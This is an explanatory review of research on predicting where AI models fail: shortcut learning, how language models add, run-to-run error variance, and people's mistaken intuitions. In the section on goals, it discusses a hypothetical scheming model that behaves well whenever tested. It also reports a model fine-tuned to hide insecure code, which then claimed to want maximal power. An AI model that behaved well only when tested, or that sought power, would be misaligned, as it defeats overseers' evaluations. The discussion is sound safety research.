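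where f(x) is the score for picture x and R<sub>p</sub> is the share of pixel p. Colouring each pixel by its share gives the map.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied this method to two accurate picture classifiers, a neural network and an older kind of classifier, trained on the same photographs. On horse pictures, the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag there naming the photograph's source, and nobody had noticed that these tags distinguished horse pictures from the others.

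The researchers then removed the tag from the pictures, which weakened the older classifier's preference for "horse" but hardly affected the network. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The usual test could not expose this weakness because the test pictures had the same tags, but anyone who had seen the maps could have predicted that the classifier would mislabel the Ferrari as a horse.

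Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

Inspecting thousands of maps by eye is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues partly automated the search. Their program makes a map for every picture in a category and groups similar maps. A person then decides whether each group's cue is legitimate. For the older classifier's horse pictures, the program found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

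The search also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges. In aeroplane pictures, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's answers. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected maps by hand.

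An attribution map shows where a model found its evidence but not what it used there. If a map highlights a cat's body, the model may be using the outline or the fur. Maps also depend on the method. Some methods measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, while others divide the score among the pixels. If a tag already determines the answer, slightly changing one of its pixels might make little difference to the score.

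*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used sensitivity maps of this kind to compare 84 networks with people. The human maps came from a game in which players marked the parts of a picture that would help a partner recognise the object. The researchers correlated each network's maps with the human ones and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps from two halves of the players.

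DenseNet121 matched the human maps best but reached only 38% of the human level, and more accurate networks generally matched them less closely. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, 85.8%, but its match was 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. Part of any match arises because objects are usually in the middle of the picture. The average of all the human maps, used as a guess for every picture, matched at least as well as half of the networks did.

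The players' partner was a network, so the players may have marked whatever helped a network. But Fel and colleagues found the same trend in a smaller set of maps from a version of the game with human partners.

They also tested how people and networks used the marked regions by revealing between 1% and 100% of the important pixels and asking whether the picture showed an animal. Networks with higher accuracy again tended to be less like people in how their performance improved as more pixels appeared. This comparison averages over pictures, so it can't show whether people and networks failed on the same pictures.

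The researchers then trained networks to match the human maps as well as the correct labels. For one vision transformer, the match rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. The better match is weak evidence of a new strategy because the training directly rewarded it. After the training, the transformer also used partly revealed pictures more like people do, which is stronger evidence because the training did not target it. But the researchers did not measure error consistency, so the retrained networks may still misread different pictures than people do.

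### Comparing similarities inside a model with human judgements

Two systems can look at the same part of a picture and still treat it differently. Representational similarity analysis looks for such differences in the relations between items:

1. Record the model's internal activity for each item at a chosen stage of processing.
2. Calculate the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of items.
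3. Ask people how alike the same items are, for instance by having them pick the odd one out of three.
4. Rank the pairs from most to least alike for the model and for people, then correlate the two rankings.

Suppose the items are pictures of a husky, a wolf and a sled, all in snow, and a cat indoors. These invented rankings come from a model that gives too much weight to the snow:

| Pair | People's ranking | Model's ranking |
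|---|---|---|
| Husky and wolf | 1 | 1 |
| Husky and cat | 2 | 4 |
| Wolf and cat | 3 | 5 |
| Husky and sled | 4 | 2 |
| Wolf and sled | 5 | 3 |
| Cat and sled | 6 | 6 |

The rank correlation is 0.54, but the individual pairs are more useful for predicting errors. For example, the model places the husky closer to the sled than to the cat, so if it misclassifies the husky, we would expect it to be more likely than a person to answer "sled".

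This forecast could easily fail, because a model's answer may depend on only part of its internal activity. If the last stage doesn't use the snow, the distances will look strange but the answers will be normal. Conversely, a high correlation can hide unusual errors, because a model that separates animals from vehicles as people do may score well even if it confuses similar breeds of dog.

Researchers can also train a model so that the distances between its representations move closer to people's. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) aims for human-like representations in vision models for both broad and fine distinctions. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, cites work linking human-like representations to robust learning from a few examples. That link doesn't show that training towards human judgements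 makes a model's errors more human-like. Testing that would require measuring error consistency before and after the training and allowing for any change in accuracy. Robustness would need a separate test, because improving one property may not improve another. For example, the networks trained on repainted photographs coped better with most distortions, but people found their metamers no easier to recognise.

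### How language models add

Circuit analysis aims to recover the steps a model takes. Addition is a good test case because we know exactly how the school method works. To add 36 and 59, a pupil adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 and 5 to get 9.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, does this sum. The researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original using units called features, which are easier to interpret. They then drew a graph of which features influenced the answer and tested the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

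The graph for 36 + 59 shows two parallel pathways. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. They traced the answer in this longer conversation too and found the same pathways as before. They think the model learned to calculate and to explain through different processes, and that it learned to explain by imitating its training text, where explanations usually describe the school method. Someone who relied on the model's account would therefore look for the wrong kinds of errors.

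Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a related conclusion about four open models, including two versions of Llama 3. To find which parts of a model affected its answers, they ran it on a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. About 1.5% of the neurons in each middle and late layer were enough to account for most correct answers.

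Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and others respond to whether a number is even. Each slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its rule, and the model outputs 158 because many neurons raise its score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

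The three methods predict different errors. For the two-pathway method, suppose the model picks the number with the right last digit that is closest to its estimate. An estimate of 89 for 36 + 59 would then give 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. A sum without a carry separates the two methods:

| Method | Likely error on 36 + 59 = 95 | Likely error on 36 + 52 = 88 |
|---|---|---|
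| Carrying digits | 85, from a forgotten carry | None from carrying |
| Estimate and last digit | 85 or 105, from a poor estimate | 78 or 98, from a poor estimate |
| Bag of heuristics | Depends on which neurons respond | Depends on which neurons respond |

Lindsey and colleagues did not test these forecasts on sums that the model got wrong, but they did test one pathway by causing an error. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model worked out the publication year of volume 36 of a journal, which is 1959 + 36. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected. This confirms what the feature does, but it does not show when the model will make mistakes on its own.

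Other studies describe addition differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation, like moving the hand of a clock. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that small networks trained on addition do carry digits, and found suggestive evidence that three larger language models do the same. Some of these accounts may describe the same computation in different terms, but the models may also add in different ways. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single token, caution that models that read digits separately may work differently.

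### Predicting new errors from a mechanism

The Ferrari with the horse tag shows that knowing a model's mechanism can help us predict a new error, at least when the mechanism is a simple shortcut. Addition is a harder test. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) starts from the fact that language models write a sum from left to right. To write the correct first digit of 147 + 255, a model must already account for the carry from 7 + 5, which turns the 9 in the middle column into 10 and so produces another carry.

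The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a value from a model's internal activity. When Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B were about to write the first digit, the probes predicted the middle digit of the answer much more accurately than the last one. This suggested that the models look only one column ahead. If so, they should be able to determine whether to carry when the middle digits sum to 8 or less, or to 10 or more, but not when the sum is 9.

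Baeumel and colleagues then tested both models on five sets of 100 sums with different patterns of carries. As predicted, the models had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the middle digits summed to 9. This is a clear positive case, because the researchers had used the models' internal activity to predict which inputs would cause errors.

The researchers' prediction of 97.4% accuracy on the first digit is less convincing, though the models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. The prediction treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, but a tenth of random digit pairs sum to 9, so guessing in those cases would give an overall accuracy of about 95%. Most of the measured accuracies are higher, so the models may sometimes have some information about the last column.

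By the same reasoning, models should make more errors when they add more numbers. When a model adds four numbers, the last column can carry up to 3, so a middle column whose sum ends in 7, 8 or 9 is ambiguous. This happens 30% of the time with random digits. Accuracy did fall as the researchers gave the models more numbers to add.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a more precise account of a newer model, Qwen3-4B, adding three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model has a continuous internal signal for how much the columns to the right contribute, and rounds it down to get the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the ones to 11, so the signal for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Errors occur when noise pushes the signal past a whole number. If δ is the part of the signal after the decimal point and σ is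 the noise level, then

probability of error = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

Wen and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.05. At a signal of 1.51, an error is practically impossible. In 162 + 253 + 182, the signal is 1.97, and the formula gives a 27% chance of an error, most likely 697 instead of 597, though the noise may be lower for such short numbers. A person using the school method would not find this sum especially hard, since it needs only one carry.

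Across the 10,000 problems, errors did cluster where the signal was close to a whole number. The formula explained about 80% of the variation in the error rate, but the researchers had chosen σ to fit the same data, so this doesn't show that the formula can predict new errors. Better evidence for the account comes from a separate experiment, in which they pushed the model's internal activity towards a higher or lower carry. Answers near a threshold changed after a smaller push than answers far from one.

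They also used the mechanism to catch mistakes. A program read the column sum and the carry signal from the model's activity and replaced any digit that was inconsistent with them. It corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged, raising overall digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. The model's internal activity therefore revealed some of its errors before anyone relied on the answer, although this check missed most of them.

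Knowing where a method fails can also help developers repair it. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes a small network that looks for carries in only the two preceding columns, so it should fail when a carry has to travel further. Quirke and Neo (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, found that their own small networks failed on these long chains of carries. After they added such examples to the training data, most networks exceeded 99.999% accuracy. The same remedy worked less well for KataGo, perhaps because the hard cases are much easier to list in addition than in Go.

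In the bag-of-heuristics study, Nikankin and colleagues found only a weak internal sign of when Llama 3 would fail. They compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. They expected fewer heuristics to apply to the problems it got wrong, but on average more did. The neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer when the model failed, but the difference is probably too small to predict individual errors reliably. They had also located the circuit using only problems the model solved, so they may have missed whatever causes the failures.

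Researchers can also predict a model's behavior without correctly explaining what causes it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined many small models, including some that judged whether brackets balance. The sequence ")(" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but does not balance, so a model that only counts brackets will wrongly accept it. Some models had attention patterns (records of which parts of the input a model draws on) that tracked violations of the rule that brackets must nest correctly. These patterns predicted which models would apply the rule to unfamiliar inputs, even when causal tests suggested that the patterns interfered with applying it.

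For larger models, the best evidence comes from their answers rather than their internal activity. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first, the model shifted a number by a few places, as if it had written it in the wrong columns. In the second, it carried from a column that totalled 9 or failed to carry from one that totalled 10.

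The carrying mistakes resemble those that Baeumel and colleagues predicted for smaller models, but the match isn't exact, because a column's own two digits can add up to 10, and looking one column ahead would then be enough to get the carry right. The shifts seem to come partly from how models divide numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Pupils also misalign columns, but we would not expect their accuracy to follow that pattern.

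None of these circuit studies covers a leading model from 2026. Lindsey and colleagues studied a small commercial model from 2024 and got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outsiders usually can't repeat such work on closed models, because it requires access to the model's internal activity. Newer models may also reason at length or run code before answering, which introduces failures that no one could predict from an addition circuit. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it did much better, but it still made mistakes when it failed to use the code or miscopied the result.

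## Errors that repeat and errors that vary from run to run

Knowing how a model adds can help us predict which sums it tends to get wrong, but we often still can't predict whether it will get a particular sum wrong on a particular attempt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs.

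Suppose a company uses a model to read the dates on American invoices. If the model always reads 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March, an accountant who notices the pattern can predict the error and correct for it. If the model makes this mistake on a random fifth of its attempts, the accountant can learn the rate but can only forecast a 20% chance of error on the next such invoice. The varying error is easier to notice, though, because two runs on the same invoice would give different dates about a third of the time, while the consistent error would give the same wrong date every time.

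### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians divide a predictor's error into *bias*, the error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and *variance*, the spread of the attempts around their average. They usually get the attempts by training a model many times. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead run one trained model many times on the same question.

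One version of their measure uses the Brier score. For a question with four options, we write each answer as a list of four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let y be the list for the right answer, f the list for a single run, and m the average of f over many runs. Then

average of ‖f − y‖² = ‖m − y‖² + average of ‖f − m‖²,

where ‖f − y‖² means the sum of the squared differences over the four options. The left side is the error. On the right, the first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

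error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance).

For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors.

If a model always picks the same wrong option on a four-option question, its average answer differs from the right answer by 1 on both the option it picks and the correct option, so its squared bias is 2. Its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. If a model picks the right option 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time, its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. Its variance is 0.72, which is also the probability that two runs give different answers. Its error-incoherence is 0.72/(0.48 + 0.72) = 0.6.

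| Answers over many runs | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong option every time | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 40%, each wrong option 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Right 90%, one wrong option 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Right 10%, one wrong option 90% | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

The last two models are equally consistent, since each departs from its usual answer 10% of the time. But their error-incoherence differs greatly because one is usually right and the other usually wrong. The term "incoherence" can therefore be misleading, because a model that rarely fails can score close to 1, while a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0.

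### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included MMLU, GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (real software bugs) and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. On MMLU and GPQA, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance on those two benchmarks includes the effect of changing the examples.

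They grouped the questions by how long a model reasoned on average and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning and, on the software tasks, with the number of actions the model took. In their blog post about the paper, they call this the most robust finding.

One possible explanation is that small random slips accumulate. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a slip that the model never corrected, about 63% of 100-step runs would contain at least one. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance accumulates in roughly this way, but they did not test what causes it.

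Runs with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence than shorter runs on the same question, although their accuracy was about the same. The researchers split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length to control for difficulty, because models reason longer on harder questions and may also guess more on them.

This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. Some questions may have one option that is easy to justify briefly and several that a long argument can make plausible. Long runs on those questions would give more varied answers because of the question itself. A larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. We wouldn't expect that reduction if length alone were the problem. Unusually long reasoning may instead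 be a sign that a model is struggling to settle on an answer.

If a model reasons for much longer than usual on a question, any error it makes is less likely to recur in the next run. But the longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, so length is not a good indicator of a wrong answer.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that as outputs from models trained by reinforcement learning get longer, a model's most common answer is more often correct, but its individual answers vary more from run to run. Longer reasoning can therefore improve a model's most common answer without making any single run much more reliable.

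The variation may also have several causes that need different remedies. An agent (a model that takes actions over many steps) might forget an instruction from the start of a long task, and repeating it just before the decision should help. It might fail to look up an available fact, in which case a prompt to check first would help more. Or it might have two conflicting instructions and follow a different one each time, which neither remedy would fix. Error-incoherence combines all of these in one number, so a developer can't tell from a high value what to change.

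### Whether larger models fail less consistently

The relationship with model size is less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned. As the models got larger, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but tended to rise on the hardest, though they describe the rise as noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

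Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that the measure itself can produce such a rise. The study's main results use a different formula from the Brier version, based on the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the right answer. When a model answers with a single letter, Graham and colleagues show that this version is approximately

runs that depart from the model's most common answer / runs that miss the right answer.

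If a model gets a question right in eight of nine runs, its only error is a departure from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is 1. If it gives the same wrong answer in eight of nine runs and the right answer in the other, its error-incoherence is 0.125. The Brier version gives similar values, 0.89 and 0.11. When a model's answers to a question are split between the right answer and a single wrong one, the Brier version equals the model's accuracy on that question.

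Better models can therefore score as more incoherent even if they change their answers less often. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions ten times, with these results:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same wrong answer in all ten runs | 40 | 10 |
| Questions with two wrong answers in ten runs | 20 | 15 |
| Questions right in all ten runs | 40 | 75 |
| Runs that miss the right answer | 440 | 130 |
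| Runs that depart from the usual answer | 40 | 30 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The large model is more consistent and more accurate than the small one, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high. This is because most of the small model's errors are consistent, and the large model avoids most of those.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original study's data, including how often two runs of a model disagree and how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They found the same on GPQA. This is strong evidence that the larger models in these families are more consistent overall, even where variance makes up a greater share of their error.

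These results don't contradict Hägele and colleagues' definition, which deliberately separates the composition of errors from their number, but they make it misleading to say that larger models become more erratic. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues more cautiously describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

The same criticism weakens the finding about reasoning length less. Models were less accurate on questions that took longer, which should tend to lower the ratio, but the ratio rose. Accuracy hardly differed between the runs compared on the same question. Faulty answer keys could still explain part of the pattern across questions. A model that consistently gives the true answer to a mismarked question appears to make a consistent error, and such cases would be a larger share of the errors on easy questions, where models make few real mistakes.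 Faulty keys less easily explain the result from comparing runs on the same question.

### When wrong answers agree

Hägele and colleagues also tested a form of Schneier and Sanders's proposal to repeat a question and combine the answers. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the squared bias stayed the same. For the model in the worked example, averaging eight runs would reduce the variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and leave the squared bias at 0.48, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.6 to about 0.16.

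In practice, users often take the most common answer instead of an average, and this can make things worse. A model that is right 40% of the time and picks each wrong option 20% of the time will nearly always win such a vote, given enough runs. But if it is right 40% of the time and picks one particular wrong option 50% of the time, the vote will nearly always be wrong. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express the difference as a *truth margin*:

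truth margin = share of right answers − share of the most common wrong answer.

The margin is 0.2 in the first case and −0.1 in the second. More runs of the same model make the outcome more certain but can't change the sign of the margin.

Reasoning seems to make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning. Each model's parameters are the same in both modes, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

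In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the 32-billion-parameter model on GPQA's hardest questions, the probability rose from 61% to 74%. Most of the individual differences are uncertain, so the evidence is their consistent direction. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors could have come only from questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that a model got wrong at least twice in each mode. Reasoning still made wrong answers more likely to match in all nine comparisons with enough data.

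At first, this seems to contradict Hägele and colleagues, who found that errors vary more when models reason longer. But turning reasoning on is a different change from letting it run longer, and the two studies also measure different things. Althoubi compares only wrong answers with one another, while error-incoherence also counts switching between right and wrong answers. These invented figures for a four-option question show how both can rise together:

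| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 20% | 60% |
| Wrong options | 30%, 30%, 20% | 40%, 0%, 0% |
| Chance that two wrong answers match | 34% | 100% |
| Chance that two runs disagree | 74% | 48% |
| Error-incoherence | 0.46 | 0.60 |

With reasoning on, the model is more accurate and more consistent, and it always gives the same wrong answer when it errs. This makes it easier to predict which wrong answer to expect, but the model's error-incoherence is higher.

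On the main mathematics benchmark, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining error for both reasoning and non-reasoning models, even though concentrated errors might make voting less useful for reasoning models. Althoubi found that reasoning reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from an average of 37% to 14%, which left fewer questions on which wrong answers could win the vote.

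Shen and Yao also found that wrong answers were often the same, especially in larger models and those designed for reasoning. Their evidence is weaker because they looked only at questions where the most common answer was wrong, which favours cases in which many wrong answers match.

More reasoning may not fix a consistent error either. Shen and Yao first asked Qwen3-8B for an immediate answer and then asked it to reason through the same question. After reasoning, the model repeated 26% to 62% of its wrong first answers, depending on the benchmark. Asking it to choose between its own answers did not help much. When an answer from partway through the reasoning disagreed with the final one, the model chose the final one more than 95% of the time. On one benchmark, it never chose the earlier answer when that answer was correct.

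Consistent errors are also harder to detect by rerunning the model. Althoubi cites a study of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in fifteen runs. A detector that looked for disagreement between runs did slightly worse than chance at finding these errors, though it worked well on errors that varied.

Other models can help correct a model's errors if they make different ones. Shen and Yao asked three other models to answer whenever the original model's intermediate and final answers disagreed. This raised average accuracy by about 3 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 2.5 for Qwen3-8B. They report that the improvement depended on using a mix of models, but one of the helpers had 70 billion parameters, so some of the improvement probably came from greater ability. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that larger models make increasingly similar errors, even when different companies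 develop them, which may make a second model less useful as a check.

### From test errors to goals

Beyond exam questions, Hägele and colleagues wanted to understand how highly capable AI might fail. Many researchers worry that such an AI could consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend. The study's title comes from an earlier conjecture by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent, like a "hot mess". If this is true of AI, its failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing the wrong goal. The blog post describes a hypothetical AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

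If a model schemed against its developers and consistently brought about an outcome they did not want, its errors would count as bias under the study's definition, as the researchers have pointed out in response to critics. The researchers also think a powerful model is safer if its errors are mostly variance rather than bias, because its separate runs would be less likely to work towards the same bad outcome.

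This reply is correct about the definition, but a schemer might behave well whenever researchers tested it. Its few measured errors could then be ordinary random mistakes, and its error-incoherence would be high. A low rate of consistent error on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. And if a model's errors are rare but catastrophic, it is not very reassuring that they vary.

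A consistent error doesn't show that a model has a wrong goal either. GPT-4's tendency to count 29 letters as 30 would be classed as bias, but the likely cause is a preference for common numbers. Most of the study's tasks measure whether a model knows a fact or can fix a program, so bias on them mainly reflects consistent misunderstandings and missing skills. Hägele and colleagues also believe their models were trained towards goals close to the intended ones. They warn that if developers reward the wrong behaviour, bias could become the main source of error as models improve.

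In one experiment meant to study goals more directly, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably. But the smaller networks often got stuck because they lacked the ability to follow the correct path, not because they had a different objective. The networks also always took their most likely next step, so the variance reflects differences between starting points, not between repeated runs from the same one.

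Questions about a model's own intentions seem more relevant, but answers to them can vary for reasons other than incoherence. Sonnet 4 changed its answer to one question about being disconnected in nearly every run, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable. Graham and colleagues point out that a perfectly coherent agent may give different answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference between the options. In one study they cite, GPT-4o's choices varied when researchers forced it to choose which nation's citizens to save, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that every time.

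Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions that they considered clear and important, such as whether someone who has had four beers should drive home. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into mutually incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, each took the same position every time on 71% to 94% of the questions.

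This suggests that some of the inconsistency in earlier studies came from unclear questions. It doesn't test the finding about reasoning length, because the researchers turned reasoning off or set it low. Nobody seems to have repeated the original measurements on the leading models of 2026.

Graham and colleagues also tested versions of GPT-4.1 deliberately trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. One had learned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. Asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible answers. Asked about unintended goals, it answered in one run that it wanted as much power as possible, and in another that it broke rules only to make the world better. The training had made this model inconsistent rather than single-minded. But its score on a test of school mathematics had also fallen by 16 percentage points, so some of its contradictions may reflect a general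 loss of ability. Other models in the study contradicted themselves more than GPT-4.1 without losing any mathematical ability, so lost ability can't explain all of the inconsistency.

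## Whether people can anticipate where a model will fail

Most people who rely on a language model guess how it will do next from the few things they have seen it get right or wrong, without running it 30 times on the same question or tracing its circuits. We judge other people the same way. If a new colleague can solve differential equations, we assume she can add, because almost everyone who has learned to solve differential equations has already learned addition.

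A model need not have learned things in the order people do, so it can fail a task that people find easy and solve a similar one that they find much harder. Researchers call this uneven boundary between what an AI can and cannot do a *jagged frontier*. The term became widely known through a 2023 study of management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors. According to the summary in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), access to GPT-4 made the consultants less productive when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

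Some unevenness in AI abilities causes little trouble because people expect it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a success rate of only 12% for robots on real household tasks, at a time when software agents are improving fast, but nobody assumes that a robot can load a dishwasher because a chatbot writes good code. People are surprised when a model does well on one task and fails on another that looks similar. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) adds that people notice their own weaknesses and compensate, like a student who works harder after getting a D. According to the paper, models are worse at monitoring themselves, and our intuitions about how their abilities carry over from one task to another are badly wrong.

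### Projecting human difficulty onto a model

Dreyfuss and Raux describe these intuitions with a simple formula:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI.

If λ is 1, a person assumes that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI, and if it is 0, the person correctly judges what is hard for the AI. The theory also assumes that people credit an AI with a single level of ability in each field, so they take failure on an easy problem as strong evidence of low ability and success on a hard one as strong evidence of high ability.

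On 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests, the August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right and adults recruited online got 67%. ChatGPT's success on a problem had no detectable relation to how many people failed it.

Another 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's answers, and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find harder, but expected success fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for a person. ChatGPT's actual success barely depended on how hard people find a problem. When participants saw ChatGPT fail one problem, they lowered their forecast for a second problem more if the first was easy for people.

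Other experiments had similar results. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their predictions were closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. This experiment tested predictions of choices rather than errors. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, and still did after seeing evidence against it.

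### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured such inferences across many more subjects. Their *human generalization function* takes a question, a model's answer to it and a second question, and gives a person's belief that the model will answer the second question correctly.

Each participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, of which 57 were school and professional subjects from MMLU and 22 came from a set of reasoning problems chosen to be hard for language models.

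For most random pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's minds about how it would do on the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, has little bearing on arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used more of those in each later stage of the survey. The resulting 18,972 judgements overrepresent such pairs.

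People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given two pairs of questions, one in which the first answer changed people's beliefs about the second question and one in which it did not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was correct were right 60% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. By BERT's estimates, a wrong answer changes people's beliefs about another question 46% of the time, and a right answer 32%.

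These regular inferences can still be wrong. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, kept track of players swapping positions in a football match. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a second, nearly identical problem, but it failed that one.

### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues point out that people decide which questions to give a model, so a model's performance in use depends on their expectations as well as its ability. They imagine a weaker model that can do only arithmetic, and a stronger one that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is more elementary.

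Suppose a user has 100 questions on arithmetic, 20 on single-variable calculus and 60 on multivariable calculus, and each right answer is worth one point. After a few trials, she correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic. She then sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem and gives it all the questions.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
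| Single-variable calculus | Not entrusted | 20 wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Not entrusted | 60 right |
| Accuracy on entrusted questions | 100% | 89% |
| Total if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 100 | 140 |
| Total if a wrong answer costs 10 points | 100 | −40 |

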